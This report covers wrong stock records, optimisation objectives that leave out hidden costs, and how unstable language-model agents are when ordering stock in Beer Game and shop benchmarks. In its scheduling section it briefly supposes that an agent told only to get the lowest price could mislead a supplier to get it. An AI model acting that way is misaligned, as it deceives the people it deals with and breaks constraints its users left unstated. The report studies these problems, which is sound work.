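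In the dm study, DeHoratius and colleagues used each method to list products to count, then checked how many of the hidden empty shelves found by the students were on the list. A simple rule worked best. Counting the 4% of products with the lowest recorded stock found 42% of the hidden empty shelves, over eight times as many as a random list. The Bayesian method found 39%. Listing the products that had gone longest without a count, which is roughly what a fixed counting schedule does, performed poorly. So did rules based on days without sales, perhaps because dm already counts such products every day and had corrected the obvious cases.

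However, the simple rule was worse than random selection at finding wrong records in general. The best guide was the number of units sold since the last count, but using it to choose which 4% of products to count still found under 9% of the wrong records.

Wrong records for slow-moving products were hard to find with every method. Among fast-moving products, the best lists contained over 60% of the wrong records that a perfect list of the same length would have found, compared with no more than 40% among slow-moving ones. Staff therefore have to check the shelves for slow-moving products without waiting for sales data to indicate a problem. At dm, they do this on "zero-balance walks", noting every gap they see, and a full walk takes about two hours in an average store. Managers considered the walks inefficient because the stock records for the gaps were usually correct, but staff can spot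 gaps in slow-moving products as easily as in fast-moving ones.

### Target Canada: products in stock only on the screen

The American retailer Target opened its first Canadian stores in March 2013 and sought creditor protection there in January 2015. *The Last Days of Target* (Castaldo, 2016) reconstructs the failure from anonymous interviews with close to 30 former employees. Target planned to open 124 stores by the end of 2013, using an SAP system that was new to its staff. Young assistants, who had to enter details of about 75,000 products on a tight schedule, typed inches instead of centimetres, swapped widths and lengths, and left fields blank. An internal team estimated that about 30% of the information was accurate, compared with 98% to 99% at Target in the United States.

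Target Canada knew its product records contained errors before it opened any stores. In autumn 2012 its buyers stopped their normal work for two weeks to check every field with the suppliers. This removed the worst errors, but many product and shelf dimensions were still wrong, and the replenishment software needed exact dimensions to calculate when a shelf needed filling. When the three test stores opened, Target Canada's president switched the software off, and staff checked the shelves by eye until later that year. Meanwhile, the warehouses overflowed because Target had ordered as if the new stores would sell as much as established American ones, and because the warehouse software could not process a shipment whose boxes differed from the record.

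Head office screens often showed products as in stock while store staff were phoning to ask where the products were. Part of the explanation emerged only in 2014. Target judged its business analysts by the percentage of their products that were in stock, and a low figure meant a call from a vice-president. If an analyst switched off automatic replenishment for a product, the software stopped reporting it as out of stock, but also stopped sending the warehouse orders for more. Castaldo's sources say some analysts did this on purpose, though two people involved in the discovery thought mistakes with unfamiliar software may have contributed.

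Target's new president ordered the replenishment function fully switched on, which revealed that in-stock percentages were very low. Staff then built a tool that reported whenever someone turned replenishment off and checked for a legitimate reason, such as the end of a season. Analysts lost access to the controls for some products. Target also finally installed a program that rejected bad entries, such as a barcode number with a missing digit.

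Wrong stock records were only one cause of Target Canada's failure. In its court filing, the company blamed "a number of factors" for losses in every quarter since the stores opened, and Fortune (2015) also pointed to run-down stores in the wrong neighbourhoods. By late 2014 the shelves were much better stocked, but when Target's chief executive toured stores the following January, he found few customers. Some shoppers had probably stopped coming after finding empty shelves in 2013, so the effects of bad data are hard to separate from those of bad locations.

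### Starbucks: a counting tool that miscounted

One remedy for wrong records is to count stock more often, and Starbucks tried to make counting faster. In September 2025 it introduced Automated Counting, an app made by the startup NomadGo, in its North American coffee shops. A worker held a tablet up to the shelves, and the app counted milks, syrups and other supplies using the camera and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. Restaurant Technology News' *Starbucks Deploys AI and AR to Speed Inventory Counts* (2025) reported that the company expected the counts to support smarter restocking. According to GeekWire's summary of a later Fast Company investigation, the aim was to cut an hour's work to 10 or 12 minutes.

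Starbucks' stock-counting app confused similar types of milk and missed some products, Cunningham (2026) reported for Reuters. Starbucks' launch video showed it overlooking a bottle of peppermint syrup. GeekWire reported that reflections in shiny refrigerators sometimes doubled the milk count, creating phantom stock, which the app was meant to eliminate. *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports shift supervisor Carl Addison's account that the store did not receive enough of a product when the app overcounted it, and that the app became less accurate over time.

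A new count replaces the old one, so a random error lasts only until the next scan, but an error with a fixed cause, such as a reflection or an unfamiliar carton, can return at every scan. TechRadar reports that staff had to step in when the app failed to recognise products or tell them apart. Rechecking uses up the time the app was meant to save. In stores with poor Wi-Fi, workers sometimes lost a whole scan halfway through.

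Starbucks retired the tool on 18 May 2026 and told staff to return to counting milk and beverage supplies by hand. The return was simple because they had never stopped counting other products that way. The company told Reuters that it wanted to "standardize how inventory is counted", and in February it had said that the tool improved product availability. By July, a spokesperson was more direct, telling GeekWire that when the tool "fell short", the company listened to feedback and changed course.

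NomadGo's chief executive, David Greschler, called the decision "a complete surprise" and attributed it to a change in leadership and strategy. The startup's system had reached 99% accuracy in controlled tests, but new packaging, a form of drift, could require up to six weeks of retraining. The developers sometimes learned of a new design only when it was already on the shelf. Others who worked on the tool blamed Starbucks' back-end computer system, which dates from the 1990s.

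The two accounts are compatible, because a tool can pass a test with familiar cartons and still fail when the holiday cups arrive. Even 99% accuracy might not have been enough. If that figure means that 99 in 100 product counts are right, and each store counts 50 products, the 11,300 company-operated stores would produce about 5,650 wrong counts in every round. Hand counts contain errors too, and Starbucks has not published a comparison of the two methods. Even perfect counts could not have filled every shelf, because in early 2024 more than two-thirds of the shipments reaching Starbucks' distribution centres were late or incomplete, according to The Next Web's *Starbucks pulls its AI inventory tool nine months in*.

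### How the errors came to light

Starbucks' baristas could spot a miscount immediately because they could see the milk, but the company took about seven months to act. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Why the Starbucks AI inventory tool failed at full scale* that Starbucks told NomadGo on 3 April it was dropping the tool, but waited another six weeks to tell the baristas.

At Target, shoppers complained on social media soon after the first stores opened, and store staff complained by telephone. Neither group could tell whether a shelf was empty because of a late lorry, a wrong measurement or a switched-off setting. Only employees with access to the replenishment software could find the switched-off settings, but turning a setting off improved the figure that should have warned them of the problem.

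The shop with no honey may get no complaints, so its best chance of discovering the problem is a count that does not depend on the ordering software. If 2% of the shelves recorded as stocked are actually empty, a person who checks 100 of them at random has an 87% chance of finding at least one empty. Slow sellers are as likely to be checked as fast ones. Repeated samples would show the manager roughly how common the problem is, but somebody would still have to find the other empty shelves.

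## How can a scheduling or dispatch system meet its target and still do harm?

Counting stock exposes a false record but not a wrong objective, such as the stock target that let the coffee run out. A program that schedules staff or dispatches vehicles also has a wrong objective if its target leaves out a burden that falls on someone else.

Suppose a program plans the lorry rounds from the supermarket's depot to its shops. The full cost of a plan is

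full cost = drivers' and vehicles' time + shops' losses from late deliveries

but the program minimises only the drivers' and vehicles' time, because the depot pays for that and has the figures. Each round includes some slack, meaning spare minutes in case of traffic, and the depot saves £1 for every minute of slack it cuts. The shops lose little at first, because a lorry rarely needs all its spare minutes. Their losses then grow quickly, as most deliveries become late and each delay carries over to the next shop. If cutting *c* minutes costs the shops c²/20 pounds, the results are:

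| Slack cut from a round | Depot saves | Shops lose | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | £10 | £5 | £5 gain |
| 20 minutes | £20 | £20 | No gain |
| 30 minutes | £30 | £45 | £15 loss |

A planner working by hand might find 10 minutes to cut, which is worth doing. A better program finds 30 minutes and triples the saving in the depot's own figures, but the company as a whole loses money. Misaligned optimisation can therefore get worse as the software gets better, depending on how fast the hidden cost grows. If the shops lost only 50p for each minute, however many the program cut, the company would keep gaining from further cuts.

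Agents that receive their goals in words have the same problem, because people seldom write down every harm they want to avoid. In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) drew 94 test tasks from seven companies that use AI agents in their core business. They point out that such work has unstated constraints. For example, an agent told only to get the lowest price could mislead a supplier to get it.

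### Overbooked patients

Clinics overbook because some patients don't turn up and an empty slot wastes a doctor's time. Many use machine learning to predict who will miss an appointment. According to Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, the usual scheduling method then minimises

w₁ × all patients' waiting time + w₂ × doctor's overtime + w₃ × doctor's idle time

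where each weight *w* reflects how much the clinic cares about that item. The lowest total comes from putting the patients with the highest predicted risk of absence into overbooked slots, or right after them.

Suppose a clinic has to book two patients into one 20-minute slot. If each has a 10% chance of missing the appointment, both turn up 81% of the time, and one of them waits 20 minutes. If each has a 30% chance, both turn up only 49% of the time. The scheduling program therefore double-books the patients with the 30% risk, and total waiting falls. But when one of those patients comes, there is a 70% chance that the other is there too, so the average wait is seven minutes, compared with none for a patient who has a slot to themselves.

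Samorani and colleagues used data from a large specialty clinic whose Black patients were more likely than others to miss appointments. Standard scheduling methods made the Black patients wait about 30% longer. The methods' objective includes total waiting time but not the difference between groups. If the clinic filled its overbooked slots at random, total waiting would be higher, but no group would have more than its share of those slots.

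Samorani and colleagues removed the gap, at a similar total cost, by changing the objective. The new version minimises the waiting time of whichever racial group would wait longest, rather than the waiting time of all patients. They also tried methods that ignored race, but none was both fair and efficient. A clinic that wants this result therefore has to record its patients' race and use it in scheduling.

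INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), a press release from the journal's publisher, applies the 30% figure to "doctors' offices and other healthcare facilities" in general. This is too broad, because the figure comes from one clinic's data. At other facilities, the gap would depend on how much attendance differs between groups and how heavily the facility overbooks.

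### Steadier shifts at Gap

Shops commonly schedule staff to match predicted sales, which makes shifts change from week to week. A simple objective for this is

cost of paid hours + penalty for having too few staff for the predicted sales

A scheduling system can meet its target and still do harm when it treats an hour of work as equally useful whether the worker has had the same shift for months or heard about it last week. It leaves out how unsteady hours affect the staff and, through them, sales.

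The clothing chain Gap let researchers test this in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago between November 2015 and August 2016. The researchers changed the scheduling in 19 randomly chosen stores and left the other nine as they were. The changes included fixed start and end times for shifts and the same shifts each week for staff, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity*.

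*Doing Well by Doing Good*, the journal article on the experiment, reports that sales rose by 3.3% and hours of labour fell by 1.8%, which together raised productivity by 5.1%. The comparison counts every store in its assigned group, whether or not its managers fully adopted the new practices, which matters because the keenest managers might have done well anyway. The researchers also interviewed managers and analysed individual shifts, and concluded that staff put in more effort and found it easier to work their scheduled hours.

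The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) gave the first results. HuffPost's *Steady Hours Boost Retail Worker Productivity And Sales, Study Finds* reported a 7% rise in median sales, twice the later estimate, which is the safer figure. HuffPost also reported that the participating stores took in nearly $3 million more, but that Gap had not committed to stable schedules.

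Gap's ordinary records could not have revealed this gain. If every store has unsteady shifts, the records don't show what a store would sell with steady ones. Suppose a store takes $100,000 a week but would take $103,300 with steady shifts. A forecast based on past sales predicts $100,000, the program schedules enough staff for that amount, and the store takes $100,000 again. The forecast looks accurate because it already includes the loss, just as the honey forecast fell because the shelf was empty.

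Some of the variation in schedules may have been unnecessary. UNC Kenan-Flagler, the business school of one of the lead researchers, asks whether the market or something else causes it. If a head office keeps moving delivery dates, for instance, the program will adjust everyone's shifts, and the result will count as efficient.

### Louisville's school buses

It took research to find the harm at the clinic and at Gap, but parents in Louisville, Kentucky, could see the harm there on the first day of school. Jefferson County Public Schools was short of bus drivers, so in 2021 it hired the routing company AlphaRoute to redesign its school start times and bus routes to need fewer drivers. The district had used 770 routes in 2021–22, and AlphaRoute's plan for August 2023 used 567 buses.

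Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program*, an audit that the district commissioned, shows how the objective changed. The district said it wanted to increase efficiency "in order to improve student experience", with less crowded buses and shorter rides. AlphaRoute's notes on this aim began with "reduce bus count" and did not mention crowding or ride length.

In simplified form, the program minimised

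number of buses, provided that each bus reaches its schools within the permitted times

This objective has no penalty for lateness because the plan is supposed to rule it out. But whether a bus is late in the plan depends on how long the planners assume loading takes. The district had suggested 60 seconds for each stop and 10 seconds for each pupil, with a question mark after both numbers. AlphaRoute changed these to 30 and 5. For a run with 15 stops and 50 pupils, this cuts the planned loading time from about 23 minutes to under 12. If the district's guesses were right, a bus with three such runs would end the morning 35 minutes behind. AlphaRoute also cut the margin before the opening bell from 15–20 minutes to 5. Both changes made it easier to reduce the number of buses in the plan, but pupils and drivers would bear the consequences if the assumptions were wrong.

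On 9 August 2023, 68% of the bus arrivals with GPS data came after the opening bell. The share was 45% at schools starting at 7:40 and 82% at those starting at 9:40, as you would expect if buses fell further behind with each run. Prismatic Services cautions that the GPS system may have wrongly recorded some buses as late. WDRB's *JCPS responds to audit that blamed district, bus route service* reports that some pupils got home at nearly 10 p.m. Loller, O'Brien and Schreiner (2023) reported for the Associated Press that the district cancelled more than a week of classes, and that AlphaRoute had similar problems in two Ohio cities the year before.

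The choice of objective doesn't explain everything that went wrong. The plan overlooked two schools and gave no stops to about 1,500 pupils who had permission to stay at their old schools. These were ordinary errors, and the district had little time to fix them because it received the final routes about three weeks before term. AlphaRoute blamed some 5,000 stops that appeared in the system after it had delivered its plan. But Prismatic Services' estimates of the extra stops the district needed to correct faults in the plan add up to almost exactly that number.

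Louisville Public Media (2024) reported that AlphaRoute's chief executive called some of the audit's findings untrue and that a senior district official accused the lead auditor of making "patently false" assertions. The company later sent board members a 16-page rebuttal (Louisville Public Media, *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board*, 2024).

A late school bus is easy to notice because everyone knows when school starts and a parent is usually waiting at the other end. Several days before term, the district's leaders already had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. After receiving the routes, its transport coordinators worked 35 days in a row to fix them, but they had too little time before schools opened.

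Other harms were less visible and lasted longer. AlphaRoute had expected its redesign to reduce mileage, but the district's buses drove 45% more miles in December 2023 than in December 2022, although both months had 16 school days. Some staff told the auditors that drivers were routinely working as much as 12 hours a day. A target for the number of buses does not measure mileage or drivers' hours.

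### Pizza Hut's delivery software

A lawsuit over pizza deliveries raises the possibility that software can do harm by giving information to people with a different objective. Chaac Pizza Northeast runs about 111 Pizza Hut restaurants in the eastern United States. In May 2026 it sued Pizza Hut over Dragontail, an AI system that Pizza Hut requires its restaurants to use for managing kitchens and deliveries. The account below comes from Chaac's *Plaintiff's Original Petition* (2026), and no court has tested it.

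Chaac's restaurants depended on DoorDash drivers for deliveries. Managers used to request a driver by entering each order on a tablet. Chaac alleges that Dragontail let DoorDash see when each pizza went into the oven and when the next orders would be ready, and that drivers then waited up to 15 minutes to collect several orders at once.

A driver could have good reason to do this. Suppose that a round trip takes 20 minutes for one order, or 25 minutes for two orders to neighbouring streets. Two separate trips take the driver 40 minutes. Waiting 10 minutes for the second pizza and delivering both takes 35. The driver saves five minutes, but the first customer's pizza leaves ten minutes late. The driver's objective is

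waiting time at the restaurant + driving time

and the missing term is the time that a finished pizza spends getting cold.

Chaac alleges that the time between oven and departure rose from under 5 minutes to as much as 20. It says more than 90% of orders used to arrive within 30 minutes, but only about half did afterwards. It also says sales in New York City had been growing about 10% a year and then fell about 10%. It puts its total loss at more than $100 million.

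Pizza Hut first said it was reviewing the claim and could not comment in detail, according to Restaurant Business' *Franchisee files lawsuit against Pizza Hut over mandatory tech*. Food On Demand reported that the company later broadly denied the allegations in a court filing of 8 June. The Texas Business Court's *Opinions* page lists no ruling in the case between 12 August and 19 November 2026, but it would not show a settlement or a routine order.

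Dragontail may not be the main cause of Chaac's losses. Restaurant Dive notes that Pizza Hut's same-store sales had been falling since late 2023 and that Americans were cutting back on pizza. Pizza Hut had also replaced Chaac's own DoorDash contract with a national one, which Chaac says weakened its control over drivers. After the software arrived, Chaac's sales fell 1.1% in Maryland and Washington and 0.43% in Pennsylvania. Those are poor results for a company that had been growing much faster, but they are close to the 1% decline Chaac gives for the whole chain in 2025. Only Chaac's New York sales did far worse than the chain's.

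Chaac Pizza Northeast also says it discovered the cause "only recently", nearly two years after the software reached New York. Pizza Hut's till system had recorded delivery times before the change. If it kept doing so, both companies could have seen the slowdown long before anyone agreed on the cause.

### Finding the missing cost

The dispute would be easier to settle if Pizza Hut had left some of Chaac's restaurants, chosen at random, on the old system. Such restaurants are called held-out sites, and Gap's nine unchanged stores served the same purpose. The calculation is

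effect = change at sites with the new system − change at held-out sites

If sales fall by 10% at restaurants with the new software and by 4% at the others, the software accounts for about 6 percentage points of the drop. The other 4 points come from whatever is affecting every restaurant.

With few sites, chance variation can hide a real effect. If sales growth varies between similar stores with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a single comparison of 19 stores with nine others has a standard error of 5 × √(1/19 + 1/9), or about 2 points. A measured difference of 3 points could then easily be due to chance. Halving the standard error takes four times as many stores, or better use of the data from each one.

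Held-out sites also mislead when they share resources with the rest. If drivers are kept waiting at restaurants with the new software, fewer are free to serve the held-out restaurants nearby. Deliveries slow at both, and the comparison makes the harm look smaller than it is. Some operations are hard to split, for example when one bus serves three schools. Louisville had planned to start with new times at a few schools in August 2022, but then decided to change everything a year later instead. A trial on that scale might have shown how long pupils actually take to board.

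A switchback trial avoids the problem of shared drivers. The whole city switches between the old and new systems, say by the day in random order, and the company compares the two sets of days. This works well for delivery times, which respond within the hour, but badly for effects that last longer than a day. A customer who gets a cold pizza on Tuesday, under the new system, may not order on Wednesday, under the old one, and the lost sale is then counted against the old system. Longer periods reduce this error but leave fewer periods to compare. Gap could not have tested steady shifts this way, because switching every other week would have made the shifts unsteady.

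Paired counter-measures are cheaper. The owner pairs each target with a second measure that gets worse if the system meets the target by shifting harm elsewhere. Louisville could have paired the number of buses with late arrivals and drivers' hours, and the clinic could pair total waiting time with each group's waiting time. Pizza Hut could pair drivers' time per order with the minutes each order waits on the rack.

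This method works only if somebody thinks of the cost in advance and has data on it. Louisville counted its bus passengers only once a year, so its planners could not have checked how full the buses were. A counter-measure can also become a target itself. Once managers reward people for it, some will improve the figure without improving anything else, as some analysts at Target Canada reportedly did with their in-stock percentages.

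A company that buys scheduling software can't assume the vendor has done this work. In Lu and colleagues' survey of 27 AI product companies, 63% had little confidence that updating the model improved their product, and about a quarter had no explicit criteria for judging it.

Complaints can reveal harm that nobody thought to measure, but only if the people affected recognise it and report it. A patient who waits 20 minutes does not know that others waited less, and a customer with a cold pizza may order elsewhere instead of complaining. Workers who depend on a manager for their hours may keep quiet even where the law protects them. In Louisville, some of the district's staff told Prismatic Services that they feared retaliation if colleagues learned what they had said, and the auditors heard this more often than in their other work. Complaints also have to reach someone who can change the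 system. Chaac says it asked Pizza Hut for help with its falling sales and received neither an explanation nor support.

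## How stable are language-model agents when they order stock?

A fixed reorder rule always places the same order when given the same stock record and forecast. A language-model agent may not, because the model generates its answers partly at random. It might order 10 cases in one run and 14 in the next from the same inputs. The effect of this variation depends on how the rest of the supply chain responds to it. Researchers have mostly studied this with a classroom exercise from the 1960s.

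### The Beer Game

In the Beer Game, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory form a supply chain. Each week, the first three order beer from the next firm up the chain, and the factory decides how much to brew. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs 0.50 a week, and a case owed to a customer costs 1.00. In the standard version, customers buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week from then on.

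That one change is enough to cause the bullwhip effect. Suppose the retailer keeps four weeks' sales in stock or on order. When weekly sales rise from 4 cases to 8, its target rises from 16 to 32, so it orders 24 cases: 8 to replace what it sold and 16 to reach the new target. The wholesaler, which used to receive orders for 4, now receives one for 24. Even if it moves its forecast only a fifth of the way towards 24, from 4 to 8, its own four-week target rises by 16, so it orders 24 + 16 = 40. The distributor therefore receives an order for 36 more cases than before, although customers bought only four more.

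The usual measure is

bullwhip ratio = variance of the orders a firm places ÷ variance of the orders it receives

and a ratio above 1 means that the firm amplifies the swings. Some studies divide by the variance of customer demand instead, which shows the amplification up to that point in the chain.

One classic cause is that firms read a trend into a single large order. They also save up small orders into big batches, stock up during discounts, and order more than they need when supply is short, as Cisco's customers did. Another cause is that people forget the supply line, the stock they have ordered but not yet received. A player who is 10 cases of beer short orders 10, receives none the next week, and orders another 10.

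*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found the same effect in teams of identical agents, although their orders varied much less than those of human players in earlier studies.

### Thirty runs of the same game

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave all four roles to agents and compared them with student teams at Georgia Tech. In the best set-up, the agents also received current customer demand and had a spending limit, and their costs were 80% lower than the average student team's.

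The 80% figure overstates how much better the agents did than a typical student team. In the 20-week version of the game that produced it, the agents' average cost was 652 and the students' was 3,207, but a few teams with very high costs raised the students' average. Measured against the median team's cost of 1,735, the saving would be 62%, and the best team's cost was 696, close to the agents' average. GPT-5 mini, with no extra help, had costs a third lower than the average team's but higher than the median team's. It is also unclear which model achieved the 80% saving, because the model is Qwen-3 4B in the paper's text but Qwen2.5 3B in its results table.

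Long and colleagues measured reliability by running a 25-week game 30 times for each model, with the same instructions and customer demand every time.

| Agents | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending cap | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
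| Qwen-3 4B after further training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than twice its average. Costs varied even more among the student teams in the 20-week game, from 696 to 8,785, but each team was made up of different people. A firm that buys an agent presumably expects it to be as consistent as a single employee.

Long and colleagues call the underlying pattern agent bullwhip. It compares a firm's order in the same week across repeated games, whereas the ordinary bullwhip ratio compares the firm's orders from week to week within one game. In week 15, for example, the retailer's orders were almost identical in all 30 runs of the Qwen model, while the distributor's and factory's were widely scattered. The scatter also grew over time at each firm, because a slightly larger order in week 3 changes the stock level the agent responds to in week 6.

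To separate this from ordinary swings in demand, they split the variance of an order in two:

variance of order = variance of the average order across demand patterns + average variance of the order within one demand pattern

The first term is the demand part and the second the decision part. Suppose demand is equally likely to be calm or busy, and the factory orders 40 cases on average in calm games and 60 in busy ones. The demand part is then 10² = 100. If orders also have a standard deviation of 15 between runs with the same demand, the decision part is 15² = 225. Better information about customers can reduce the demand part but won't necessarily reduce the decision part. When the researchers held customer demand at 4 cases every week, which makes the demand part zero, orders still varied, and they varied more further up the chain.

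### Why voting failed and spending caps helped

A common remedy for random answers is to ask the model several times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues did this for every order, with 10 samples and then with 100, and the runs differed about as much as before. Taking the median did not help either. They conclude that the model has no stable ordering rule for the vote to recover, and that many of its samples repeat the same mistakes, such as overreacting to a backlog or ignoring the supply line. The vote can also be unstable. If 51% of the model's answers are 10 cases and 49% are 30, a vote of 100 samples will often come out at 30.

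The chain then magnifies whatever randomness is left. In a simplified model by Long and colleagues, each firm multiplies the variance it receives by at least

G = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² ÷ (2 − λ)

where θ is the number of weeks' demand that the firm keeps in stock or on order, and λ is how far it moves its forecast towards the latest order. With the numbers from the wholesaler above, θ = 4 and λ = 0.2, G is about 3.3. If each agent's target stock varies at random with variance *s*², the decision part of the factory's orders is at least

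2*s*² × (1 + G + G² + G³) ≈ 103*s*²

A standard deviation of one case in each agent's target therefore becomes at least 10 cases at the factory. If voting halved the randomness, the standard deviation at the factory would still be at least 5 cases. The simplified model allows negative orders, so these numbers are only a guide.

The spending cap limited each agent's total spending to twice total customer demand. For the Qwen model, it cut the average cost by 22% and the highest cost by 45%. A program outside the agent enforces the cap, so it works with any model. The cap also stops the panic orders that follow an empty shelf. But the researchers knew total demand in advance, which a real firm doesn't. If demand triples, a cap at twice the expected amount will keep the agent from buying enough to meet it. The cap also can't help when an agent orders too little.

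Further training lowered the average cost the most. Long and colleagues let the agents play many simulated games and reinforced the decisions that led to lower costs than in comparable games. This worked when all four roles trained one shared model. When each firm trained its own model on its own costs, the chain did worse than with no training, which is a problem for independent companies that won't pool their data. Firms also can't retrain a model this way if its developer keeps the weights private.

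### Newer models

The models in that study date from 2025. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, tested four much more recent ones. Their supply chain has an importer in place of the distributor and a port between the importer and an overseas factory. Daily customer demand is a random number from 0 to 8, and the agents know this. In normal weather, all four models passed the classic test, because on average every firm's orders varied less than customer demand.

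The four models still had higher costs than a simple rule that orders up to a fixed target each day, mainly because the worst two held too much stock. The researchers had tuned the rule's targets to this demand, which gave it an advantage. All four models had lower costs than a formula based on how people played an earlier Beer Game.

The researchers then added a warning on day 11 that a typhoon had a 50% chance of closing the port for three days from day 17. On day 15, an update changed the chance to 70% or 30%. The importer would lose about 12 units in a closure, so the expected loss at the first warning was 6 units. The best simple policy raised the importer's target by half the expected loss, left the other targets unchanged, and saved a little money on average.

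| Model | Cost above the simple rule, normal weather | Rise in expected cost caused by the warning | Extra units ordered, days 11–15, if the update says 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 4% | 3% | 12.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 16% | 4% | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 7% | 46.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77% | 16% | 33.1 |

To cover the full expected loss, the importer would have had to order 14 extra units. The increases for the two GPT models could be due to chance, but the warning raised costs for both Claude chains on all ten demand patterns tested. Most of the models also stocked up at the retailer and wholesaler, which don't import anything, and those orders drained the importer's stock just when it needed a reserve.

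Opus bought more extra stock than Sonnet but lost less, so the size of the reaction was only part of the problem. An importer's order could get through before the port closed only if the agent placed it on day 11 or 12. Sonnet placed 27% of its extra orders on those days and then kept ordering while the port was shut. It also took the least account of stock already on the way, and at the retailer and the factory it ordered slightly more when more was coming. Joo and colleagues ran all four models with little reasoning time, and more might have helped.

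An agent can identify a problem and still order badly. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four models from earlier in 2026 run an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks, with hidden troubles such as port congestion and failing suppliers. In their written reasons for each order, all four models identified 84% to 88% of the troubles, usually in the week they began. Yet two of the four cost more on average than a rule that ignored every sign of trouble. DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure by ordering 80 units when it was selling about 20 a week and already had 117 on the way. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly identified a congested port, so a manager who read only its diagnosis would have found no error, but it counted 104 units stuck behind the congestion as available and ordered nothing while its shelves were empty.

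### Order batching and unrepeatable results

Small models made for cheap, high-volume use still show a strong bullwhip effect. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested three of them in a four-firm supply chain for 12 periods, with and without a fire at the supplier's plant. With the models, the variance of the retailer's orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, compared with 6 to 7 times for a textbook ordering rule. At the supplier, the far end of the chain, the models' order variance was 13 to 179 times that of customer demand. An even simpler rule, ordering exactly what the customer ordered, produced a ratio of about 1 at the retailer and no shortages, so the textbook rule is not a demanding standard here.

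Much of the variance came from batching. GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions. One retailer running on Luna ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units, a variance of 91. Its customers bought 12 units a period, give or take 3, which implies a variance of at most about 9. Real firms batch orders to save on delivery charges, but the game had no fixed charge per order.

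Bigger models may no longer produce the bullwhip effect, but the two November studies differ in more than model size. Joo and colleagues told their agents how demand was distributed and asked them to minimise the whole chain's cost, while each of Amar's agents ran its own company and was scored individually.

Amar also repeated some games with the same model, instructions and customer demand. In one case, the supplier's bullwhip ratio was 8 the first time and 134 the second. The fire seemed to make the factory's orders six times as variable in one round of games and to make almost no difference in the other. Three games per condition were far too few to tell whether the fire had an effect. Results for the current large models are also uncertain, because Joo and colleagues sampled each decision only once and so could not separate the model's randomness from the effect of different demand.

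Another problem in Amar's first round came from the software around the agents. In 22 of DeepSeek's 288 decisions and 8 of Luna's, the model returned no usable answer, for example because it hit a usage limit. The game recorded each of these as an order of zero. In a real company this would be a silent failure, because a missing answer would look the same as a decision not to buy.

### Too few restocks and too much of the wrong stock

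Most companies that try an ordering agent will have it manage their own stock, not a whole supply chain. *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) had seven models run a simulated online clothing shop for 30 to 45 days. In 178 of 693 trials, the agent restocked too little, too late or only its main products. In 60 trials, it never placed a purchase order. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the agent in 41 of those 60, and in one of them it let the stock fall from 1,603 units to zero. No model performed as well on average as a script that followed simple rules.

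Most of the models did much better in a year-long test, which used different agent software and had no planned shocks. Gemini's average score was 0.50 out of 1, but hardly any of its nine runs scored close to that. In five runs, it ran the shop and averaged about 0.80. In the other four, it decided that a background program was running the shop, waited, and scored about 0.1.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 vending machines that share a warehouse, over 180 simulated days. GPT-6.1 Sol ended with 309,000 yuan in cash and stock, compared with 211,000 for a conventional stock-control program. The other four models finished between 92,000 and 148,000. Over three runs per model, the standard deviation was about 11% of the average for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 46% for Kimi K3.

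Kimi K3 once planned 49 deliveries to machines after seeing that the warehouse held 4,701 units in total. The system rejected all 49 because the warehouse did not have enough of the products being delivered. In another run, Kimi placed the same order for 21 products six times in about a month, including some that had not sold in that time. The warehouse already held 2,158 units of one of them when the agent bought 80 more. The system accepted these purchases, just as the ERP system in Ivanov and colleagues' tests accepted well-formed but unwise entries. Shi and colleagues present these as individual cases and don't estimate how common they are.

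Total stock and average cost are poor guides because both can hide serious failures. A warehouse can be full while the best-selling product is missing, and a low average cost can include a run that would bankrupt a small supplier. In the vending test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted less stock than any other model, at 0.16%, but its machines were completely empty on a quarter of all machine-days.

### What to test before deployment

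The most useful test is to run the agent many times on the same demand and look at the worst runs. Suppose one run in 30 goes badly wrong. Three runs have only a 10% chance of including such a case, and 30 runs have a 64% chance. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one, a firm needs

ln(0.05) ÷ ln(29/30) ≈ 89 runs

That is affordable for small models, since Amar's whole experiment cost less than a dollar in model fees. The runs should also be long, because the differences between their results grow over time.

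The firm should test the exact combination of model and agent software that it will use. *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agent designs as the retailer in a Beer Game. With DeepSeek-V3, the design in which several copies of the model discuss each order had the lowest cost, and the most expensive design cost almost three times as much. With GPT-4.1, the discussion design had the highest cost. Both models are old, but the result is a good reason to repeat the tests whenever the vendor changes the model.

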